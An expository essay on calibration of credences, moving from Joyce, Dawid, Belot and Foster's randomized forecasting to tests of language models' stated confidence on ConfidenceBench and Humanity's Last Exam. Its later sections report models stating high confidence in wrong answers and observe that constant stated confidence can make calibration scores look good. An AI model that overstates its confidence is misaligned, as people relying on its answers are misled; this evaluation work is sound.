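Joyce argues for the rules of probability in a different way. He lists six conditions on a measure of inaccuracy and proves that, on any measure that meets them, credences that break the rules are less accurate, whatever happens, than some credences that obey them. The Brier score meets his conditions. If someone has credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in not-heads, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 however the coin lands, while credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.50. Joyce proves the theorem by finding the credences closest to the person's own that obey the rules, and he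 doesn't need similarity classes.

Joyce's proof also depends on its conditions. If we measured inaccuracy by plain distance, credences that break the rules of probability could be more accurate than credences that obey them. Suppose exactly one of three propositions is true. A credence of 1/3 in each gives a total distance of 4/3 from the truth, but a credence of 0 in each gives a total of 1. One of Joyce's conditions rules out plain distance by requiring that, when two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate. Patrick Maher objected that Joyce's reasons support only the weaker claim that the halfway set is no less accurate, and that the proof fails with that claim.

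Calibration can help fill this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a test for measures of inaccuracy that Williams and Pettigrew took from Ramsey's remark about toadstools. If someone must give the same credence to every proposition in a set, the measure should rate the share that are true as the most accurate credence. Plain distance fails because, when two of three propositions are true, it rates a credence of 1 as more accurate than 2/3. Williams and Pettigrew prove that a continuous measure that adds up the inaccuracies of the separate credences passes the test exactly when it is strictly proper. Calibration and accuracy therefore agree about people who can't tell the propositions apart, and they conflict in Joyce's table because the person in the second row can tell them apart.

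Joyce doesn't equate accuracy with justification either. He says we also want our beliefs to be informative, simple and well justified, among other things.

### Why coherent people expect to be calibrated

Philosophers call credences coherent when they obey the rules of probability. A coherent person who gives 0.7 to each of a set of propositions must expect 70% of them to be true on average. But they needn't expect to be well calibrated. They might think the share will be either 50% or 90%, with equal probability, in which case they would be sure that their calibration score will be 0.04.

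But if they learn the outcomes one at a time, they will gradually find out which share is right and move their credences towards it. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proves a more general result. Dawid assumes that a forecaster starts with coherent credences about everything that might happen and learns each day's weather before making the next forecast. Her forecast is always her credence in rain given what she has learned so far. We choose which days to test her on, using any rule that relies only on information available before each day's outcome. For example, we might choose the days after rain, or the days on which her forecast is close to 0.3. If the test includes infinitely many days, she is certain that the gap between her average forecast and the share of wet days on those days will shrink towards zero.

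The proof uses the difference between each outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and the forecast. After a forecast of 0.7, the difference is 0.3 if it rains and −0.7 if it doesn't. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, whatever has happened before. To her, the running total is like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets. The expected square of each difference is at most 1/4, and she expects differences on separate days to be uncorrelated, so the expected square of the average difference over n test days is at most 1/(4n). Over 10,000 days, she therefore expects a typical gap of at most 0.005 between the average forecast and the frequency of rain. Dawid uses a convergence theorem for fair games to show that she must also give probability 1 to this gap shrinking to zero as the number of test days grows.

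The theorem doesn't require a forecaster to think that the weather on different days is independent, or to start with sensible credences. It applies even to Ira, who is coherent and certain that the moon is made of green cheese. So someone's expectation that they will be calibrated is no evidence that they will be. That expectation also can't help a coherent person choose between credences, because they are already certain that their own will be perfectly calibrated in the long run.

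### Certainty that looks like a fault

Dawid thought his theorem raised a problem for the theory of coherence. Forecasters are often badly calibrated, and a realistic forecaster wouldn't be too sure of doing better. But a coherent forecaster must give probability 0 to being miscalibrated in the long run. Dawid accepted a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability 0 to a possibility we can't reasonably ignore, and thought miscalibration was such a possibility.

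Suppose the forecaster announces a temperature each day that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Over the next hundred days, the maximum exceeds her figure eighty times. If each day was like the toss of a fair coin, as she believed, the chance of this happening at least eighty times was less than one in a billion. We would expect her to start announcing higher temperatures, and she may already have done so, because her forecasts take account of the record. But after the hundredth day, she must still think that tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding her latest figure. If she raises that figure because her earlier ones were too low, she is treating it as both her real opinion and a mistake.

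Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat her own credences like the output of a statistical system, which people use while it seems to work and modify when it doesn't. He admitted that this is incoherent, and that nothing guarantees it will lead to better forecasts.

Joseph Kadane replied in a comment published with the article. He found it reasonable to believe that, in the infinitely distant future, he would have learned everything about the next day's rain except irreducible chance. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about the limit. The theorem assumes that the forecaster has already worked out how to respond to every possible record, including a bad one, so Kadane asked why she should change her mind when one of them occurs. He added that nobody could work all this out in advance.

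Kadane's last point weakens the paradox for real people. Someone who has never considered a certain kind of evidence can learn from a bad record that their starting credences overlooked something. They can revise those credences without having been irrational, but they lacked the complete set of opinions the theorem assumes.

### Weather that defeats the forecaster

Dawid wondered whether any coherent set of credences could be calibrated no matter what happened. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. That same year, Dawid published a version of the argument that applies to any rule, coherent or not, that turns the record so far into a definite forecast.

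No forecaster can stay calibrated if it rains exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5. Over an infinite run of days, the forecast must be below 0.5 infinitely often or at least 0.5 infinitely often. In the first case, the average forecast on the days below 0.5 is less than 0.5, but it rains on all of them. In the second, the average forecast on the remaining days is at least 0.5, but it rains on none of them.

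Suppose, for example, that a forecaster starts with no idea how common rain is, so each day she sets its probability at (wet days + 1)/(all days + 2), counting the days so far. Suppose also that it rains whenever her forecast is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. Her first five forecasts are 0.5, 1/3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the weather is dry, wet, dry, wet and dry. The pattern continues forever. If we group all the forecasts near 0.5 together, she looks well calibrated, because it rains on about half of those days. But within that group, it rains every time her forecast is slightly below 0.5 and never when it is exactly 0.5.

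In Oakes's own version, the chance of rain is a function of the forecast and never equals it. On days with a given forecast, the frequency of rain therefore approaches a different number. The function must jump somewhere, because if the chance of rain varied continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would equal the chance it produced, and the forecaster could look for it.

None of this contradicts Dawid's theorem. Some possible sequences of weather would make the coherent forecaster miscalibrated, but she gives them probability 0. These cases aren't a serious objection to calibration theories of justification either, since Dunn and Tang don't require a process to be calibrated in every possible world. Weather that reacts to forecasts is like the evil demon. A person's process may be calibrated in all nearby situations even though a demon could make it miscalibrated.

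### Belot's criticism

In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot argues that the defeating sequences are less exceptional than the forecaster thinks. He uses a notion of size from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness. Two sequences of weather are near each other if they agree for a long time at the start. Topologists treat sets they call "meagre" as negligible, and they call a property typical if only a meagre set of sequences lacks it. Belot proves that, for any forecasting rule, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a meagre set. This is true even if we check only whether the rule is right on average in each of two groups of forecasts, those below 0.5 and the rest.

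His proof uses a game in which two players take turns writing the next stretch of the weather record. Ann wants the forecaster to be calibrated and Bea wants her not to be. On her turn, Bea writes rain on days when the forecast is below 0.5 and no rain on other days, until the average error on one of these two kinds of day is at least 0.25. If Ann has written a thousand days on which the forecasts were perfectly right on average, Bea needs at most another thousand to do this. She can do it on every turn, so the average errors never both settle down to 0. Because Bea can always win, a theorem about such games implies that the set of weather records on which the forecaster is calibrated is meagre.

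A coherent forecaster is therefore certain that she will succeed, even if she knows that success is rare in this sense. Belot doubts that rationality can require such certainty. He makes a related argument in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) about people who expect their credences in a hypothesis to converge to the truth.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), respond to that related argument by claiming that the topological standard is itself immodest. If a coin is fair and the tosses are independent, the frequency of heads is certain to approach one half, yet the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set. In a topologically typical sequence, the frequency swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Someone who always gave probability 0 to meagre sets would be certain of these swings, and no number of tosses would change their mind.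 Cisewski and colleagues suggest instead that a person is modest if shared evidence can resolve their disagreements with others.

This reply seems right about topology. We have no reason to expect the weather to be typical in Belot's sense, and plenty of evidence that frequencies often stabilize. But Dawid's original worry was that a forecaster who knows how often forecasters are miscalibrated still has to be certain that she won't be, and that worry doesn't depend on topology.

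Other replies change the theory of credence. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* lists several, including representing opinions by ranges of probabilities and dropping the rule that lets people add up the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities. Dropping this rule allows a person to doubt that they will converge to the truth. However, Gong et al. argue that the resulting, supposedly modest credences can be deceptive, because they can converge to certainty in something false.

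Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and asks which questions cause the problem. A finite record can settle whether it will rain in June, but not whether it will ever stop raining for good. She shows that converging to the truth is typical for several classes of fairly simple questions, and that every sufficiently complex class includes questions for which it isn't. This limits Belot's argument about convergence but doesn't help with calibration, where he proved that failure is typical for every forecasting rule.

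### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. An adversary who picks the weather may know her method, the whole record and the probability that she will choose each number today, but must pick today's weather without knowing which number she will draw. Belot points out that randomising doesn't help if the adversary can see the forecast before choosing.

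Foster later found a simpler version of the method, which works roughly as follows. The forecaster uses only the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each number stands for a range, so that 0.3 covers frequencies from 0.25 to 0.35 and 0.4 covers those from 0.35 to 0.45. Before each forecast, she checks how often it has rained after each number:

1. If the frequency for some number is within its range, or she has never used that number, she announces it.
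2. If not, it has rained too often after 0, since it can't have rained too seldom, and too seldom after 1. So somewhere in between there are two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower and too seldom after the higher.
3. She picks one of these two at random, and is more likely to pick the one with the smaller imbalance.

Suppose a forecaster has announced a 0.3 chance of rain on 100 days, of which 45 were wet, and a 0.4 chance on another 100 days, of which 30 were wet. The two ranges meet at 0.35, and a rate of 0.35 would have given 35 wet days for each forecast. The 0.3 days therefore included ten wet days too many, and the 0.4 days five too few. She next announces 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3.

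If it rains, the surplus of ten will grow by 0.65 if she has announced 0.3, and the shortage of five will shrink by 0.65 if she has announced 0.4. The surplus is twice as big, but she is half as likely to announce 0.3 as 0.4. If we measure the total imbalance by adding up the squares of the surpluses and shortages, the expected increase and decrease cancel out, apart from a remainder of less than 1. The same is true if it stays dry, so the weather makes almost no difference to the expected imbalance.

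The expected sum of squares grows by less than 1 a day, so after 10,000 days it is below 10,000, and the imbalance for any one number is typically no more than about 100 days. As a share of all days, the imbalance shrinks towards 0. In the long run, for every number she uses more than rarely, the frequency of rain is inside or very near the right range. Her calibration score ends up no higher than about 0.05², or 0.0025, and she can make it smaller by using narrower ranges.

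Foster's method is a harder case for the view that calibration is enough for justification than the forecaster who announces 0.2 every day. That forecaster at least knew how often it rains in her city. Someone who uses Foster's method needs to know nothing about the weather, and can forecast share prices or football results the same way. Dunn can't say that her calibration is an accident, because it holds in every situation where the outcome doesn't depend on the random choice behind that day's forecast. By that standard she is more securely reliable than an expert with a barometer, whose reliability depends on the barometer continuing to work.

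A calibration theorist may object that the announced numbers aren't credences, because the forecaster doesn't become more confident of rain when she draws 0.4 instead of 0.3. That's true of ordinary people, but we can imagine someone whose confidence does vary this way because of a quirk of the brain. Their credences would be as well calibrated as the announcements, but few people would call those credences justified.

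Tang's theory gives a better result than Foster's method when wet and dry days strictly alternate. A forecast of 0.5 every day would satisfy Foster's method, since it rains on half of the days. But anyone could tell from the forecaster's record that tomorrow will be wet. Given that record, the frequency of rain is far from 0.5, so her credence violates Tang's requirement to take account of her total evidence.

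### Calibration within groups

One could also keep the calibration test but apply it to smaller groups of cases. Dawid's theorem covers tests on days chosen in advance, and he used one such test to show how little ordinary calibration proves. Suppose that half of all days are wet, but rain follows a wet day 80% of the time. A forecaster who uses the formula (wet days + 1)/(all days + 2) will eventually announce about 0.5 every day. She will be well calibrated overall, but on days that follow a wet day her forecasts will be about 0.3 too low.

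Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018), who were studying the fairness of computer predictions, turned this idea into a standard called multicalibration. They were concerned that a medical risk score could be calibrated for patients in general but too high for one group and too low for another. To apply the standard, we first choose a collection of groups, which may overlap. A set of predictions is multicalibrated if, within every group and for every x, the share of cases given prediction x that turn out true is close to x. The definition allows for errors in combinations of group and prediction that contain very few cases.

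This excludes constant rules when two groups have clearly different base rates, because one prediction can't match both. A doctor who gives every patient with a swollen finger a 0.7 chance of a break is calibrated overall, but fails if the groups include patients in little pain, 50% of whom have a break, or patients in a lot of pain, 90% of whom do. The forecaster who gave 0.8 both after dark cloud and after rain on the hills also fails if either sign defines a group.

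Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave a method for achieving multicalibration. It starts with any predictions, finds a group in which some prediction is clearly too high or too low, changes that prediction to the correct share for those cases, and repeats. Each correction lowers the average Brier score by the squared error multiplied by the share of cases affected. For the fingers, correcting both groups lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.17. If every correction fixes an error of at least 0.1 in at least 1% of cases, each lowers the score by at least 0.0001. The score starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the method makes at most 10,000 corrections. Calibrating within groups this way brings the predictions closer to the truth, which overall calibration didn't guarantee.

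Multicalibration, unlike refinement, can also distinguish the forecaster who ignores the morning's data from the witness who got only a brief look at the assailant. Suppose the groups are those a person can pick out using their evidence. The forecaster fails, because it rains more often on mornings when the data point to rain. The witness passes if nothing else they saw separates the cases where such a glimpse is right from those where it is wrong. This test is close to Tang's total-evidence clause, but it is stated in terms of frequencies within groups.

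The results depend on which groups we choose. If the only group contains every case, multicalibration is ordinary calibration. If every set of cases counts as a group, one group will contain exactly the true propositions, and only a credence of 1 in each of them will pass. A useful standard has to fall somewhere between these extremes, and the mathematics doesn't determine where. Choosing the groups resembles the generality problem, except that we can use many overlapping groups at once instead of finding the single right one.

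Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the groups to those that a computation of a certain size can identify. That suits their purpose, but as an account of justification it would face Tang's dilemma about which processes are available. If we include every group that someone could work out from their evidence, the woman who can't see that p is false fails because of a calculation she can't do. If we include only the groups she can recognise, a person could become justified by being less observant. A doctor who never learned that pain is a sign of a break would pass by being 0.7 confident that each swollen finger is broken. That may be right if nobody could have told him, but it's less plausible if he was taught it and didn't pay attention.

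Records also provide limited evidence about small groups. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, with ten yes-or-no facts about each. Grouping patients by all ten facts gives 1,024 possible groups, with about one patient in each on average, and a frequency based on one patient is always 0 or 1. Grouping them by only one or two facts at a time gives 200 overlapping groups with an average of at least 250 patients, which is enough to estimate a frequency. But a doctor's credence about a particular patient may rest on a combination of five or six facts that hardly any other patient shares. We then can't use the records to check whether that credence is calibrated, although it may be justified.

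## Measuring language models' stated confidence against their answers

We can't check most of a doctor's credences against a frequency, because she sees too few patients with the same combination of signs. Records are easier to collect for a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A tester can ask it thousands of questions in a day and request a confidence with every answer. The tester doesn't have to decide whether the model believes anything. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the usual measures need only a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. An answer key usually provides the judgement, but there are several ways to get the confidence.

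### Four signals of confidence

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model produces exactly that answer. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Long answers get low probabilities whether or not they are true, so researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here about 0.85. The probability also depends on the answer's wording. A model might give 0.6 to "Paris" and 0.3 to "It is Paris", and neither number is its confidence that Paris is the right answer.

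One way to avoid the wording problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as its confidence. Another is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers agree. It also gives full confidence to a mistake that the model makes every time.

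Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states in its output, such as "80%". Anyone who can read the output can use it, whereas companies often withhold the token probabilities of the models they sell. Unlike a token probability, the stated number is itself part of the text the model predicts. A model might write "60%" with a token probability of 0.99, and that 0.99 has nothing to do with how likely the answer is to be right.

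A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the confidence measured by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two on the same answers from several models. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token-probability confidence, and 60 to 78 points higher than the share of correct answers. A claim about a model's confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the tester used.

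### From prompt to grading

A test of verbalised confidence usually goes like this:

1. The tester collects questions with known answers.
2. A prompt asks the model to answer each question and give the probability that its answer is correct.
3. The tester extracts the answer and the probability from the output.
4. The tester marks the answer against the key. If answers can vary in wording, another model often does the marking.
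5. The tester compares the stated probabilities with the marks.

Some outputs contain no usable answer or confidence number. Leaving them out would make a model look better than it is if it refuses the questions it finds hardest, but counting them requires a rule for what confidence to assign. Some failures also have nothing to do with uncertainty. In one test, most refusals on questions asking for particular words from well-known books were about copyright.

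Errors in the answer key make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but the key is wrong for a fifth of the questions, easy and hard alike. If none of the model's wrong answers match the key's wrong answers, the tester will mark only 72% of the model's answers correct, and the model will appear overconfident by 18 percentage points.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

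Models can state many different numbers, so there may be too few answers at each one to give a useful frequency. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin, let n be the number of answers in it, b their average confidence and r the share that are correct. If N is the total number of answers, then

Expected calibration error (ECE) = the sum, over all the bins, of (n/N) × |r − b|

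ECE resembles the calibration score, except that it uses bins and doesn't square the gaps.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer got higher confidence than every wrong one.

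Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A always states a confidence of 0.7. Model B states 0.9 for 50 answers, of which 43 are right, and 0.6 for the other 50, of which 27 are right.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.187 |

B is overconfident by 0.04 in one bin and 0.06 in the other, which gives an ECE of 0.05. Pairing each of its 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones makes 2,100 pairs. B gave the right answer higher confidence in 989 pairs and the same confidence in 922. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (989 + 461)/2,100, or about 0.69.

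Model A has the lower expected calibration error (ECE), but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for every answer. This calibration is trivial, since anyone who knows that a model gets 70% of such questions right could produce it with a line of code that adds "70% confident" to every answer, without assessing any of them.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for people who rely on a model, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that states 2% confidence in every right answer and 1% in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but its numbers would badly mislead anyone who took them literally. This is a problem for a user who sees a single answer. It is much less of a problem for a company with a long record of the model's results, which it can use to correct the numbers.

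The choice of bins can change ECE a great deal. Suppose a model states 0.82 for 50 answers, of which 46 are right, and 0.88 for another 50, of which 39 are right. With bins of width 0.1, all the answers go into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. Their average confidence is 0.85 and 85% are right, so the ECE is 0. With bins of width 0.05, the two sets go into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. Even narrower bins can make a calibrated model appear miscalibrated. If a bin contains one answer, the share correct is 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.7 will be 0.3 or 0.7 away from it.

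### ConfidenceBench

To test verbalised confidence, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for the benchmark they describe in *Confidence Bench*. They kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. There are 50 of each of four kinds:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
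- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- recall of a particular word in a well-known book
- questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Fifteen models answered every question three times. The researchers assigned a random answer and a confidence of 25% to each refusal or unreadable output.

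The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which the researchers call the calibrated-random baseline. Five of the fifteen models did worse than this.

The last column below gives the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model A does. These scores follow from the published accuracies.

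| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

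ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. Their main evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower Brier score, but the two scores are equal to three decimal places and vary by more than that between runs. A Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration. The last column supports their conclusion better. Opus 4.6's stated confidences improve on the trivial rule by 0.079 and Gemini's by only 0.040, so Gemini owes more of its good score to being right more often.

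The last column also shows that the random baseline is a poor test. Claude Opus 4.1 does worse than someone who guesses every answer and says so, yet its confidences carry information, because it beats the trivial rule by 0.029. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, would have done far better by stating 55% every time. Nearly all its confidences are either around 25% or above 80%.

The lowest ECEs among the models, 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 0.069 for Opus 4.6, are hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model's 200 answers were spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE would be about 0.07 by chance alone, because each bin would hold only 20 answers. It would be somewhat lower if most of the answers were in the top bin. But Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, which suggests that its calibration error isn't only due to chance.

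One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute for each question, and got a Brier score of 0.105. The researchers suggest that leading models can match or exceed people at this task, but one person is too few to show that. The volunteer's published results contain a discrepancy, with accuracies that average 66% across the four kinds of question but an overall accuracy of 70.5%.

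### Humanity's Last Exam

Models look much worse calibrated on harder questions. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety developed *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions written mostly by academics. Each model is prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model marks the answer. The published calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

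When Humanity's Last Exam first appeared, every model scored below 10% and had a calibration error above 80. In the current table of 55 rows, the leading model is right on 54.8% of the questions and has a calibration error of 39. The next is right on 46.5% and has an error of 20, the lowest in the table. Wikipedia's article on the exam lists an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46 for Claude Opus 4.6, 31.6% and 49 for GPT-5 Pro, and 5.7% and 83 for Llama 4 Maverick.

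These results don't necessarily show steady progress in calibration, because a model that always states the same high confidence can lower its calibration error just by getting more answers right. If it always states 94%, its error is 86 at 8% accuracy and 39 at 54.8% accuracy, and the leading model's error is also 39. The leading model may well do something more sophisticated, but its accuracy and calibration error alone don't show it.

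A model can also reduce its calibration error by stating lower confidence in general. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* after o3 got a much lower error than earlier models. They kept each model's answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
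|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

The other three models would have been better calibrated if they had stated random numbers, and o3 was not significantly better than random. Its confidences ranged widely but showed no strong relation to how often it was right. The random baseline should also be easy to beat, because o3 could have brought its calibration error close to 0 by writing "20%" after every answer.

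(Three of the published errors are slightly smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. That is impossible if the calculation includes every answer, so gaps of two or three points between models may not mean much.)

The way contributors chose the questions weakens the original results as evidence that the models were making things up, though Scale Labs considered that evidence strong. A question went forward for review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance on it if it was multiple choice. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On a test built from the 200 it missed, it would state 80% confidence and always be wrong. Later models weren't part of the filter, but they may share the weaknesses of those that were. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation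 FutureHouse also suggested in 2025 that the answer given for around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions was wrong.

The overconfidence is still real, and it matters to anyone who relies on a model for hard questions, because 93% confidence with 8% accuracy is badly misleading. But the result doesn't show how a model would do on the questions people ordinarily ask it.

### What developers publish

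Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of other benchmarks reported for every family but no calibration results, though OpenAI had reported them for GPT-4. In the table for Humanity's Last Exam, two of the 55 rows lack a calibration error, including the one for Anthropic's recent Sonnet 5.5.

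In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This isn't a calibration result, since a model can be unsure of a right answer or sure of a wrong one. To support the claim, Anthropic needs evidence of uncertainty other than whether the answers were correct.

Other published figures concern whether a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the factual questions it doesn't get right. This hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A model could lower the rate by declining at random, but it would then also lose correct answers, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems better at declining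 the questions it would get wrong. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for about the same net score. The newer model may just be guessing more often.

These rates depend on a single threshold, the point at which a model declines to answer. They don't measure whether the answers it gives with 90% stated confidence are right 60% or 95% of the time.

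### Earlier findings and what has changed

The recent tests build on work from 2022. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used the probability a model gave to "True" when checking its own answer, and the probability it gave to "IK" (for "I know"). Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state probabilities such as "61%". Both groups showed that language models could express calibrated confidence under suitable conditions.

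Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) studied models trained with human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. They found that the models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and other models whose internals they couldn't see. They found that stated confidence was usually too high and that no single way of prompting fixed this across models and datasets, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

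Later measurements show that Tian and colleagues' result holds only for particular models and methods. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested Gemma-3-4B, a small model that got only 15.7% of answers right, and found that its token probabilities were poorly calibrated (an ECE of 0.497) and its stated confidence much worse (0.783). Since the model was overconfident, an ECE of 0.783 means its stated confidence averaged about 94%. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when a prompt only asks for a percentage, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities is a substantially better guide to which answers are correct.

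Larger models no longer all behave like this. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidences on ConfidenceBench, and its answers were right more often when it stated higher ones. The larger model in each family also generally had the better Brier score. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Within the GPT-5 family, moving from the low to the standard reasoning setting improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, but the highest setting brought no further gain (0.121).

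### Predicting text and judging truth

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and a model that does this well can be calibrated as a text predictor. This means that the statements it gives a particular probability appear in real text that often, on average. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a model calibrated in this sense will produce false statements at a certain rate, even if everything it learned from was true.

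The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 true statements of people's birthdays, of which 2,000 are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source will give birthdays that weren't among the 10,000. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays that weren't in its training data. Even if it has the people's names, it has no basis for choosing among 365 dates for each person, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements. When it generates birthdays, about one in five will be wrong.

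Kalai and Vempala show that a language model's rate of false statements must be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, minus an allowance for miscalibration and some small corrections. Their argument doesn't imply a minimum error rate for facts that appear many times, or for arithmetic. Developers can still reduce false statements by further training, but this makes the model a less calibrated predictor of text.

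The theorem leaves open whether a model that is calibrated at predicting text also states calibrated confidence in its answers. When asked for one of the unknown birthdays, the same model could choose a date and state a confidence of 1/365, or about 0.3%. Over many such questions, that would match the share of its answers that were right. It could also state 90% every time, which would be very badly calibrated, and still be a perfectly calibrated predictor of birthday statements.

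A pure text predictor given an answer followed by the word "Confidence" continues with whatever number is likely in similar text. If people mostly write "95%" after sounding sure of themselves, a good predictor will too, regardless of how likely the answer is to be true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes results suggesting that some stated confidences come from imitating the language of the training data. Developers change this behaviour with further training, so imitation doesn't fully account for current models, but it can produce a number that isn't based on any assessment of the answer.

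### The same score for different reasons

A model whose stated confidence matches its share of correct answers on one set of questions, under one prompt, may be poorly calibrated on other questions. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECE of 0.069 (6.9 points) on ConfidenceBench, where it tends to be underconfident, and a calibration error of 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The measures and settings differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. The model answered 34.4% of the exam's questions correctly, so its confidence could be at most 34.4 points too low on average, and the 46-point error must come mostly from overconfidence.

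A match between confidence and accuracy may not hold under a different prompt either. Han and colleagues gave o3 a set of simple mathematics problems, of which it got about 97% right. Its average confidence was 84% and its calibration error was 24. When they asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer, its average confidence rose to 90% and the error fell to 9, though o3 still didn't explain its confidence. Dunn measures reliability over nearby situations as well as actual ones, and the same question with a few more words in the instructions is a very near situation.

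It is also unclear why the models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. The ConfidenceBench prompt defines 25 as guessing randomly among the four options. Models often state 25% for the unknowable questions, so they may be recognising such questions and following this instruction. But they answer those questions correctly far more than a quarter of the time, perhaps because some kiosk colours are more common than others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the stated probabilities may partly reflect the prompt or the model's tendency to follow instructions.

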